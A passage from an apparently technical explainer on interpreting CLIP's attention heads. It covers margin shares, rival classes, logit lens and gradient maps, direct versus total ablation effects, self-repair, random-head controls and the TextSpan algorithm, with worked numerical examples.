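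Both columns are correct. The uncorrected shares explain why the model chose "landbird" over "waterbird", while the corrected shares explain how this image differs from a typical one. The corrected shares add up to the model's margin only after we add back the constant −0.8. It would be wrong to conclude from the corrected values alone that head B pushed the duck's classification toward "waterbird", since a constant preference still affects every prediction.

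The constant part may not matter much in practice. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Debiasing CLIP* no difference between setting the heads they selected to zero and setting them to their average (mean-ablation).

The choice of images to average over also matters. Gandelsman and colleagues use ImageNet's validation set, while *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* uses its own evaluation set of people at work. In the duck example, heads that respond to the trees would stand out against an average over many kinds of photograph, but not against an average over forest photographs alone, where trees are normal.

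### The rival class

A margin share depends on which rival we choose. Suppose the class list also includes "boat", with the embedding (1, 0). Head B, which counted most heavily against "waterbird" when the rival was "landbird", now supports it most strongly, with a share of +2.8 over "boat". Head A, which favoured "waterbird" over "landbird", now has a share of zero. The heads' contributions have not changed, so it makes little sense to say a head "supports waterbird" without naming the rival.

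With only two classes, the comparison is with the other class. With more, Yeo and colleagues use the class with the second-highest probability in their method Locate-Then-Correct, which uses margin shares to find heads that carry bias. This makes sense for a single image because the prediction would switch to the runner-up first. But the runner-up can vary between images, so an average over many pictures of ducks might mix heads that separate ducks from geese with heads that separate ducks from decoys.

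A researcher can instead choose the rival class in advance to isolate one distinction. For pictures of people at work, Yeo and colleagues paired each occupation with a related one in which the opposite gender is more common, such as "flight attendant" with "pilot". They found it harder to choose rivals for CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, because the model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They paired each animal with the wrong class the model picked most often for it, and used these pairs to select the text features for correcting the model.

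Another option is to compare a class with the average of all the class embeddings, $\bar{u}$:

$$\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}, \, u_y - \bar{u} \rangle = r_y^{l,h} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y'} r_{y'}^{l,h}$$

where $K$ is now the number of classes. This is the average of the head's margin shares against every class on the list, counting the zero share of $y$ against itself. Gandelsman and colleagues do the equivalent for their segmentation heatmaps, subtracting the average heatmap over all ImageNet class descriptions. The comparison removes whatever the classes have in common, but it may say little about close decisions. A head that separates dogs from everything else would get a positive value for every breed, even if it does nothing to tell a beagle from a foxhound.

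### The class list and the template

Comparing a class with the average over all classes makes a head's value depend on the whole class list. ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, which pull the average toward dogs. Removing them would change every head's value for "waterbird", even though the heads themselves would stay the same.

Adding or removing other classes can change a head's margin share if the rival is the runner-up, but not if the rival is a single fixed class. For example, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* leaves out ten classes that drew too many predictions, including "student" and "speaker". If "student" had been the runner-up for an image of a nurse, removing it would give that image a new rival and every head a new margin share.

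The template changes the class embeddings. Yeo and colleagues use "A photo of a [class]", while Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a {class}" as their example. Both class names go into the same template, so some of its effect should cancel in the subtraction. The rest remains because the text encoder processes the whole caption together, and a template can affect one class name more than another. In the invented example, if a new template moved the waterbird embedding to (0.96, 0.28) and left the landbird embedding unchanged, the share of "everything else" would go from +0.2 to −0.12 without any change in the image encoder.

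If we average the embeddings from several templates, a head's raw score for the averaged embedding is the average of its raw scores for the separate templates, apart from a final rescaling to length 1. This average can hide disagreement between templates, so if a head's share is small, it is worth checking whether the sign stays the same across several reasonable wordings.

### Opposite signs can cancel over many images

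Averaging the shares over a dataset ranks the heads for the whole task, but it can place the most interesting ones low. For example, a head that responds only to the background might have a margin share of +0.5 for "waterbird" whenever there is water and −0.5 whenever there is land. On a dataset with equal numbers of both, its average share is zero, so it would rank below a head with a constant share of +0.1, even though the constant head never distinguishes one picture from another.

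*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a transformer that fills digits into a grid. If a digit is already in a column, one head lowers that digit's score throughout the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. The researchers found this by splitting the examples by whether the digit was present, then averaging within each group. For CLIP, the corresponding step is to average separately over water and land backgrounds. If the relevant groups are unknown, the average absolute share can still be used to find heads that often have a large effect in either direction.

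Yeo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting. For each image, they give a value of 1 to the head with the largest margin share and 0 to every other head, then average over images to get the fraction on which each head came first. Negative shares cannot cancel positive ones, but the count ignores heads with negative shares and heads in second place. It could also miss a margin made up of many small shares. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a case of this outside CLIP, in the larger models Swin and MaxViT, where individual components responded only weakly to features that they encoded well together.

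Cancellation can also occur later in an analysis. Yeo and colleagues look for biased heads by subtracting each head's value for correctly classified images from its value for misclassified ones. In ViT-B-16, head 5 of layer 11 had fairly high values in both groups, so the subtraction removes much of its value.

### The logit lens

Researchers had already used this kind of projection on language models. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies this matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. The result looks like an early prediction, and in GPT-2 these predictions gradually approach the model's final output over successive layers.

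For CLIP, the class embeddings take the place of the output matrix. Yeo and colleagues call their raw head scores a logit lens, but strictly, the logit lens applies to everything the layers have written so far, while a raw head score covers only what one head has added. Applying the output matrix to a single component is usually called direct logit attribution. If we use the same normalisation throughout, the change in the logit lens from one layer to the next equals the direct logit attribution of everything written in between.

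Like raw head scores and margin shares, direct logit attribution measures only direct effects. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) leaves out layer normalisation and writes the logits as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is a head's output, $R(a)$ is the result of all later computation and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The head's indirect effect is part of the second term.

The logit lens works better on some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One difficulty is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers, so a matrix suited to the last layer can decode an earlier one incorrectly.

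The margin shares are still correct despite this problem, because a head's output stays in the residual stream until the end, where the model projects it into the shared space as part of the final sum. But the problem limits what we can conclude from a small share. A head in layer 5 might encode the presence of water in a form that later heads can use but the final projection can't. Its margin share would be close to zero even if the prediction depended on it. The tuned lens deals with the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer. A similar translation for CLIP might reveal what early heads encode, but the translated outputs would no longer add up to the class score.

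### Cosine alignment

Some studies measure how closely a head's contribution aligns with a text embedding by taking the cosine between them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* averages each head's contributions over all the images of a profession, then takes the cosine between this average and text embeddings for the profession, gender and age. Each text embedding is an average over five phrases, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face". A head that aligns more with a gender than with the profession is a candidate for carrying bias.

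The cosine ignores the size of a head's contribution because it divides by the contribution's length. In the invented example, head A has a cosine of 0.95 with "waterbird". A head that contributed only (0.03, 0.01) would have the same cosine, but its margin share would be 0.004 instead of 0.4. The study excludes some heads using thresholds, but these are also on cosines, so a well-aligned head can pass them even if it is too weak to affect any prediction. The study therefore also tests its candidates by altering them.

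Cosine is still useful for identifying what kind of information a head writes, because a strong head and a weak one can match the same description equally well. It can't be used to divide up a class score, because the cosines of the terms don't add up to the cosine of the image representation. In the example, the three terms have cosines of 0.95, 0.75 and 1.00 with "waterbird", while the image representation has 0.98.

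### Attention weights

Attention weights show where a head collects information, but not what it does with it. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives an example from language models. Induction heads attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current word and raise the score of the same continuation. Anti-induction heads have the same attention pattern but lower that score. The two kinds of head could be told apart by their shares of the score, which would have opposite signs.

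CLIP's image encoder never receives the class names, so the attention weights for the duck are the same whether we ask about "waterbird", "landbird" or "boat". Each head's weights also add up to 1, whether the head writes a large vector or a tiny one.

Attention carries some information about the object. In Gandelsman and colleagues' segmentation test, raw attention maps labelled 65.7% of pixels correctly, nearly ten percentage points below the patch contributions. Attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, reached 60.6%.

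### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an internal number changed slightly. Unlike attention, it can depend on the text. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to make heatmaps of the image regions that matter for a given caption.

Their method takes the cosine similarity $S$ between image and text and computes its gradient with respect to each entry $o_c$ of the last attention layer's output at the class token. This gradient, $w_c$, is the importance of entry $c$. Each patch $i$ supplies a value vector with entries $v_{ic}$, and the importance of the patch is:

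$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic} \Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the patch's position. Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax attention weights are nearly zero for most patches, so they use the raw similarities between query and key instead, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The Grad-ECLIP paper tested the maps by deleting the highlighted pixels in small steps and measuring how quickly ImageNet accuracy fell, then inserting them and measuring how quickly it rose. Grad-ECLIP did best of the methods compared when both tests were combined. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions influence the prediction, but Grad-ECLIP treats the attention layer as if it had a single head, so its map cannot show which head used a region. The ReLU also sets negative values to zero, so any patch that counts against the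 caption disappears from the map.

The underlying calculation is close to a raw head score. Multiplying a head's output by the gradient would give its raw score divided by the length of the image vector if we kept the heads separate, used the actual attention weights, and held fixed both that length and everything after the head. An ordinary gradient also includes the effect of the head's output on later layers and the change in the image vector's length when one contribution changes.

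The length alone can reverse the sign. In the invented example, head B has a raw waterbird score of +3.8, but increasing its contribution by 10% turns the image vector further toward "landbird" and lowers the waterbird score from 0.980 to 0.976. The gradient for B is therefore negative, like B's margin share, and computing it doesn't require naming a rival class. However, the gradient describes only small changes, and removing a whole head is a large change.

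## Direct contribution and causal effect

We compute margin shares from a single, unaltered run of the model. To test whether they explain its behaviour, we have to change a head's output and measure the effect on the prediction. The result depends on whether we change only the head's own term in the final sum or also the input that later layers receive from it, because the head affects the prediction through both.

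### Three effects of one head

The usual change is mean-ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of images. This removes the variation between images and keeps the constant part. In the duck example, head B pushed the model toward "landbird". Suppose it contributes (3, 3) on average over photographs of all kinds.

We can make the replacement in the final sum, after the model has finished running, and leave every other term as it was. The resulting change in the margin is the direct effect:

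$$D = \langle \bar{c} - c, \; u_y - u_{y'} \rangle$$

Here $c$ is the head's contribution and $\bar{c}$ is its average. For head B, the difference $\bar{c} - c$ is (2, −2), so the direct effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = +0.8. The margin of "waterbird" over "landbird" rises from −0.2 to +0.6, and the model now classifies the duck correctly. The direct effect equals the margin share measured against the head's own average, with the sign flipped, so computing it doesn't require a second run of the model.

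We can also make the replacement during the forward pass and let the model recompute everything after it. The change in the margin is then the total effect. The difference between the total and the direct effect is the indirect effect, which comes from later components whose output has changed. Suppose head A is in the same layer as B, so B cannot influence it, but some later heads use B's output. When they receive B's average instead of its actual output, the contribution of "everything else" changes from (4, 3) to (3, 4.5).

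| What we replace with B's average | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | |
| B's term in the final sum | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 | Direct: +0.8 |
| B's output during the forward pass | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | Total: +0.3 |
| Only the input that later layers get from B | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.7 | Indirect: −0.5 |

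These margins leave out division by the image vector's length and any change in the final layer normalisation. Here the later heads cancel more than half of the direct effect. In another model they might add to it or reverse it without changing B's margin share.

The effect of the ablation also depends on which images are averaged. B's average over bird photographs alone was (1, 6). Replacing B's term with that vector moves the margin from −0.2 to −0.4, so ablating B on the same picture now makes the mistake worse.

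### The layers with large direct effects

Research on CLIP's heads focuses on the last few layers, largely because of a 2023 experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues. They replaced terms of the final sum with their averages over ImageNet's validation set (mean ablation) and measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell. In one test they replaced all the MLP terms at once. In another they also replaced the part of the heads' output that comes from the class token attending to itself.

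| Model | Unmodified | MLP terms replaced | MLP and class-token terms replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

The losses are between one and about three percentage points, so nearly all of the directly useful variation comes from what the heads collect from the image patches. The team then replaced the attention terms layer by layer, starting from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it collapsed. Those layers contain 64 of ViT-L-14's 384 heads, and the team analysed only these 64 in detail.

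The experiment doesn't test whether CLIP could do without its MLPs and early attention layers, because it replaced their contributions only in the final sum, after the late heads had run on normal input. That input included everything the MLPs and early layers had written to the patch tokens. In ViT-L-14, an MLP processes 257 tokens, but only its output at the class token appears in the final sum. Its output at the other 256 can affect the image representation only through later heads, and the formula counts that effect as part of those heads' contributions.

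### Following MLP neurons through later heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured part of this hidden contribution. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. Neuron $n$ of layer $l$ has an activation $p_i^{l,n}$ at each token $i$, and it writes that activation times a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to the token's residual stream. A later head then picks up some of this vector and moves it to the class token. Adding up these routes over all later heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

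$$\phi^{l,n}(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \big( p_i^{l,n} \, \alpha_i^{l',h} \big) \big( P \, W_{VO}^{l',h} \, w^{l,n} \big)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. It is the neuron's activation at a token multiplied by the later head's attention weight on that token. The second bracket is a fixed vector in the shared space. As with the direct terms, the calculation uses the layer normalisations from the actual run.

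The team tested this on OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a twelve-layer model with 32-pixel patches. They replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0). The attention layers with the largest direct effects are 9 to 11, so the important MLPs come just before the important heads and supply much of the information those heads move. In ViT-L-14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect extended over more layers.

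Each neuron's second-order effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images and lies almost along a single direction in the shared space. Replacing every effect in a layer with its position along its neuron's direction barely changed accuracy.

These directions also predict mistakes. For pairs of classes such as dog and deer, the team took the 100 neurons whose directions best matched the difference between the two class embeddings, and used text descriptions of those neurons to find objects that should push CLIP toward the wrong class. A language model wrote captions that combined these objects with a dog, and an image generator made pictures from the captions. On average, CLIP labelled 22.7 out of 100 of these dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when the neurons were chosen at random. The averages for the other four pairs were between 5.3 and 8.0, so the method usually fails to fool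 CLIP, but it did better than all the baselines on every pair. This is stronger evidence than a matching description, because the attribution led to new images on which the model behaved as predicted.

The formula covers only one kind of indirect effect. A neuron can also alter later heads' queries and keys, which changes where they attend, and it can change what later MLPs compute. To include these routes, the team mean-ablated the neurons during the forward pass. They call the result the indirect effect, but it includes the direct route, so it is a total effect in the terms used above. For layer 9, accuracy was 52.3% after this ablation and 29.6% after they replaced only the second-order effects.

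Removing the neurons entirely did less damage than removing only one of their routes to the output. The other routes must make up for some of the loss. The team attributes this to self-repair, in which later components change to compensate for a missing one. The comparison measures the size of the compensation in one layer of one CLIP model but doesn't identify the components responsible.

### Ablating heads during the forward pass

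*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ablates heads in every layer to find those that hurt CLIP's performance. Its Attention Ablation Technique multiplies a head's attention weight on every image patch by 0.1, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts most of the attention to the class token, so the head still runs but collects much less information from the image. Later layers recompute after the ablation, so the result is a total effect of this partial removal.

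The first experiment ablated one head at a time in the ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP, a contrastive model trained on Chinese captions. The task was retrieval, finding the right image for a caption. The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9%, which is the average of how often the right image is among the first one, five and ten results.

Eleven of the 144 ablations lowered accuracy by more than one point. Seven of those heads are in the last layer, which fits the 2023 result that direct effects are concentrated at the end of the network. But three are in the first eight layers, where direct effects are small. Ablating one head in layer 3 lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and only one head in the last layer had a larger effect. A study limited to the last four layers would have missed the layer 3 head, and the head's margin shares would probably not show its importance.

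The best single-head ablation raised mean recall to 81.1%, and jointly removing every head whose individual ablation had improved recall raised it to 82.5%. The joint removal also helped on separate test images, though the gain was smaller, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

To improve the selection, Lin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the sets of heads that best separate true image-caption pairs from false ones. On the English OpenCLIP models, the search removed 31% of heads in ViT-B, 34% in ViT-L and 40% in ViT-H. The removed heads were most common in the early and late layers. After the team added 500 ImageNet examples to the search data, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.05, 1.49 and 1.11 points respectively.

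A head's presence in the removed set is weak evidence that it is harmful. Nothing in the search favors keeping a head, so heads that make no difference can end up in the set by chance. Whether a head is harmful also depends on the task. Removing a set chosen on everyday photographs improved retrieval of natural images by about 3 points but lowered it on pictures of code, formulas and Chinese text, from 17.1% to 14.6%. The experiments do show that CLIP can lose a third of its heads in this way and classify slightly better, which would be surprising if every head with a positive margin share were necessary.

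### Redundant heads

Redundancy is one reason a head can contribute directly to a prediction without its removal changing that prediction. Suppose three heads each add +0.3 to a margin and everything else adds −0.3, for a total of +0.6. Removing any one head leaves +0.3, so the prediction stays the same, but removing all three leaves −0.3 and changes it. Each head appears unimportant when ablated alone, although the three together decide the answer. This can happen without other components compensating for the missing head, since each removal lowers the margin by exactly the 0.3 that the head contributed.

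Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, encountered this problem in ten generative vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. The models had to name the main object in a photograph. For each head, the team replaced the information it received from the image with an average and measured how much the score of the correct word fell. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

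They then ablated many heads at once, in different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top} \theta + b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every ablated one. The predicted score of the correct word is $\hat{\pi}$, scaled so that it is 0 with all heads ablated and 1 with none ablated. A head's coefficient $\theta$ is its average effect across many combinations of other ablated heads. On average, the fit explained more than 77% of the variance in every model, so the effects were close to additive, even though ablating single heads had shown almost no effect.

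To check the coefficients, Kim and colleagues started with every head ablated and switched heads back on, beginning with the largest coefficient. They needed fewer heads to recover 80% of the score this way than when they ranked heads by single ablations, by attention to the image or at random. Destroying the score took many more heads than recovering it, and the gap was larger in larger models. This pattern is expected if the heads are redundant, so that a small group is enough to produce the answer but other heads can produce it too.

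The same regression would work on CLIP's margins. Its coefficients would include indirect effects, so comparing them with the heads' margin shares would test the shares across the whole network. The generative results don't establish what that comparison would show, because image information in those models reaches the answer through text tokens and later language layers that CLIP's image encoder lacks.

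### Compensation by later components

With compensation, in contrast, the ablation changes what the other components do. The most detailed measurements come from language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score of the correct next word minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In the table above, the indirect effect of −0.5 corresponds to self-repair.

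Across several families of models, many heads in later layers showed partial and very uneven self-repair when their outputs were replaced with the outputs they gave on unrelated text. For the same head, self-repair could cancel a small part of the effect on one word and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, those effects had no clear relation to the result of removing the head. If CLIP behaves similarly, a head's share of the margin could predict the effect of ablating it fairly well on average but poorly for a particular image.

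Part of this self-repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. It comes from the last layer normalisation, whose divisor usually shrinks when we remove a head. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, a head with no other components after it changes the score by:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

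If the score is 15, the head's lost direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

In CLIP, dividing by the length of the image vector largely cancels this change. But the division can also cause a similar change, because removing a head whose output points in the same direction as the rest shortens the vector. This rescaling affects the size of a margin but not its sign.

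Self-repair can also come from later components that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP often account for much of the repair in this way, and that these neurons differ between texts. Attention heads can also contribute to self-repair this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a person's name into the answer. Two later heads that normally lower the copied name's score accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

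Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a head matters if later components would replace it. For CLIP, the answer depends on the purpose. The margin share describes how the score came about in a given run, while the total effect predicts what happens if someone disables the head. Editing the final sum and leaving the forward pass alone avoids the problem, because the later layers have already finished and can't compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues did this to reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

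Rushing and Nanda also respond to the worry that compensation makes ablation useless. They argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating effects by even a large fraction seldom changes which components rank highest. This argument works for finding the most important heads, but not for heads near the cut-off or those whose ablation the rest of the model fully compensates for.

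### Outputs that no image would produce

Ablation can also mislead because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Suppose head B writes (5, 1) for images of water and (1, 5) for images of land, and the two are equally common. Replacing B's output with its average gives (3, 3), which B never writes for any image. The later layers' response to this vector may reveal little about how they use B's normal output.

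Replacing the output with zeros is generally worse than using an average, because an average keeps the constant part that later layers always receive. Kim and colleagues chose averages for this reason. When Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in a small language model with zeros, the divisor of the last normalisation shrank on every word they examined. It shrank on 98.75% of them with averages and on 90.66% with outputs taken from other texts. This last method, resampling, always inserts an output that the head actually produces. For CLIP, that would mean replacing B's output on the duck picture with its output on another photograph, and repeating this with many photographs to average out the peculiarities of each.

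Rushing and Nanda also suggest keeping the normalisation fixed during the ablation and changing a head's output only along chosen routes. They suspect that some self-repair is a by-product of abnormal inputs and does not occur in ordinary use. The choice between zeros and averages sometimes makes little difference, though. Yeo and colleagues got the same results from both when they ablated CLIP heads to reduce bias.

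Direct effects are less prone to this problem. After we replace a term in CLIP's final sum, the altered vector goes through only the last normalisation, the projection and the comparison with the class embeddings, without passing through any more attention layers or MLPs.

### Errors in the ablation and in the measure

An ablation can also fail because of a coding mistake. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports one found while auditing existing code that was supposed to zero one head of GPT-2 small. The code zeroed the head's slice of the attention layer's output, after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads together. Anyone working with CLIP could make the same mistake, since the first 64 entries of an attention layer's output in ViT-L-14 contain something from all 16 heads. The head should instead be zeroed in the stack of head results,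 before the multiplication by $W_O$.

Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The mistake produces no error message, and the resulting ranking looks plausible. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention changes exactly one head's result in that layer.

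Huang also shows how accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. On a copying task it got 99.5%, so an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer varied smoothly in both cases. For CLIP, the margin has the same advantage. Replacing head B with its average over bird photographs doubled the margin in favour of the wrong class, but accuracy would not change because the prediction was already wrong. The layer results from 2023, which measure only accuracy, show that the early terms rarely decide an ImageNet prediction, but the margins may have moved more than the accuracies suggest.

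### Random heads as a comparison

Removing any five heads may do some damage, so even a correct ablation with a sensitive measure doesn't show whether the chosen heads are special. Testing this requires comparing them with many random sets of the same size. In CLIP, the random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones. In Lin and colleagues' single-head test, seven of the 12 last-layer heads had a loss of more than one point, compared with four of the 132 heads in the other layers. Almost any group of last-layer heads would therefore look important compared with heads drawn from the whole network.

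Huang followed this procedure on GPT-2 small, using half of the copying examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to measure those effects again. On the second half, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.051 for 1,000 random sets of heads from the same layers, and none of those sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five. Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged their effects, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together.

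The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weaker. They also affected the arithmetic task, and the difference between their effects on the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from the difference for random heads (p = 0.078). A larger repeat gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274). A head can pass a comparison with random heads because it matters for nearly every task. In CLIP, a head that seems to carry information about the background should therefore also be tested on a task where the background is irrelevant.

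The number of random sets matters as well. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative vision-language model. Each set was selected in a different way, based on how strongly the heads attended to relevant parts of an image. One test forced each set to attend to a particular region and measured how far the model's answer followed. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while single random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 did significantly better than the random sets as a group. With only one random set for comparison, as in some earlier studies, the selected heads could have looked very good or very bad depending on which random set was drawn.

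The other test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. For the two best sets, the loss was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. So the model depended on these heads for information from the image, even though forcing their attention gave no more control over the answer than forcing the attention of random heads. Running only one of the tests would have given the wrong idea of what the heads do.

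By this standard, the controls in the CLIP ablation studies are limited. Lin and colleagues compare their ablated models with the intact model and with fine-tuned ones, but not with models in which the same number of randomly chosen heads were ablated. Gandelsman and colleagues included a random control in their Waterbirds ablation, but used only five draws of ten heads.

### From a ranking to a test

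Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combine attribution with these checks in Pythia-410M, a small language model. They score each head by its direct logit attribution to the difference between two answer words, the language-model counterpart of a margin share. For CLIP, their account of what happens when we set a group $H$ of heads to zero would be:

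$$m_{\text{ablated}} = m - \sum_{h \in H} m_h + \xi_H$$

Here $m$ is the original margin, before division by the image vector's length, $m_h$ is the margin share of head $h$, and $\xi_H$ is what the shares miss, namely indirect effects and changes in normalisation. If $\xi_H$ is small, the shares predict the effect of the ablation well. Li and colleagues prove bounds of this kind, but they stress that they assume $\xi_H$ is small. The equation holds for any model because $\xi_H$ is defined as the remainder, so only an intervention can show how large $\xi_H$ is.

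They therefore use attribution only to shortlist heads. From the model's 384 heads they keep the 192 with the largest scores, cut these to 48 by ablating them one at a time, and then build up a set of at most 12 by testing heads together. They test each set for removal and recovery. In the removal test, they set the heads to zero and check whether the model's response to a change in the prompt shrinks. In the recovery test, they give the heads their average output from the opposite kind of prompt and check whether this produces the opposite response. In the duck example, recovery would mean leaving the forest in the picture, giving the suspected background heads their average output for water scenes, and checking whether the model moves toward "waterbird" as much as it does when the background really changes. The recovery test should rule out heads that pass the removal test merely because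 zeroing them disrupts the model.

The prompts were long strings of two symbols in varying numbers. Sets of one to 12 heads accounted for 65.5% to 91.6% of the model's response to those numbers, as measured by removing them. The team then ablated eight heads, chosen using only symbol prompts, while the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

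## Describing what a head responds to in words

Ablating a head can show that it matters, but not what it responds to in the image. In CLIP, we can investigate this by comparing the head's contributions with captions in the shared image-text space. If a head's contributions move toward "a photo taken in winter" for some images and away from it for others, the head probably responds to the season. Gandelsman and colleagues automated the search for such captions with an algorithm called TextSpan.

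### How TextSpan works

TextSpan handles one head at a time. It takes as input the head's contributions for many images, a pool of candidate descriptions, and the number $m$ of descriptions to return.

1. Stack the head's contributions for $K$ images as the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Pass every candidate description through the text encoder and project its vector onto the span of $C$, which contains every vector that can be built by scaling and adding the rows. This removes whatever part of a description the head cannot express. The projected vectors are the rows of a second matrix, $R$.
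3. Compute $D = R\,C^{\top}$. Row $j$ of $D$ holds the inner products of description $j$ with the head's contributions for all the images.
4. Find the row of $D$ with the highest variance and add its description to the list.
5. Remove the direction of that description, $r$, from every row $x$ of both $C$ and $R$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{\langle x, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

6. Go back to step 3 until the list has $m$ descriptions.

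The aim is a set of descriptions $\mathcal{T}$ that explains as much as possible of the variance in the head's output:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}} (c_k - \bar{c}) \big\|^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the contribution for image $k$, $\bar{c}$ is the average contribution, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects onto the span of the chosen descriptions. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives an exact formula for solving a similar problem, but its directions need not correspond to any text. No such formula exists for choosing from a fixed pool of texts, so TextSpan picks the best description in each round.

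Because the algorithm uses variance, neither the constant part of a head's output nor the sign affects the list. A description can come first because the head pushes strongly away from it on many images. The list therefore names the axes along which the output varies, not necessarily things the head promotes.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) proves that TextSpan is almost the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm. The older method skips the projection in step 2 and ranks candidates by the sum of absolute inner products instead of the variance.

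### A small example

Suppose a head's contributions have only two dimensions. After subtracting the average, the contributions for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three descriptions.

| Description | Vector | Inner products | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a beach" | (1, 0) | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
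| "a forest" | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| "a wooded shore" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |

The method selects "a beach" in the first round. Removing its direction sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The remainder of "a wooded shore" then points the same way as "a forest" but is shorter, so the method selects "a forest" in the second round.

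The list is therefore "a beach" and "a forest", which together explain the full variance of 2.5. "A beach" and "a wooded shore" would explain it equally well, since any two of these vectors span the plane. "A wooded shore" is left off the list even though it scored much higher than "a forest" in the first round, and it would have come first if the pool had lacked "a beach". So a head's label is one of several overlapping descriptions that could have been chosen.

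### What sixty descriptions preserve

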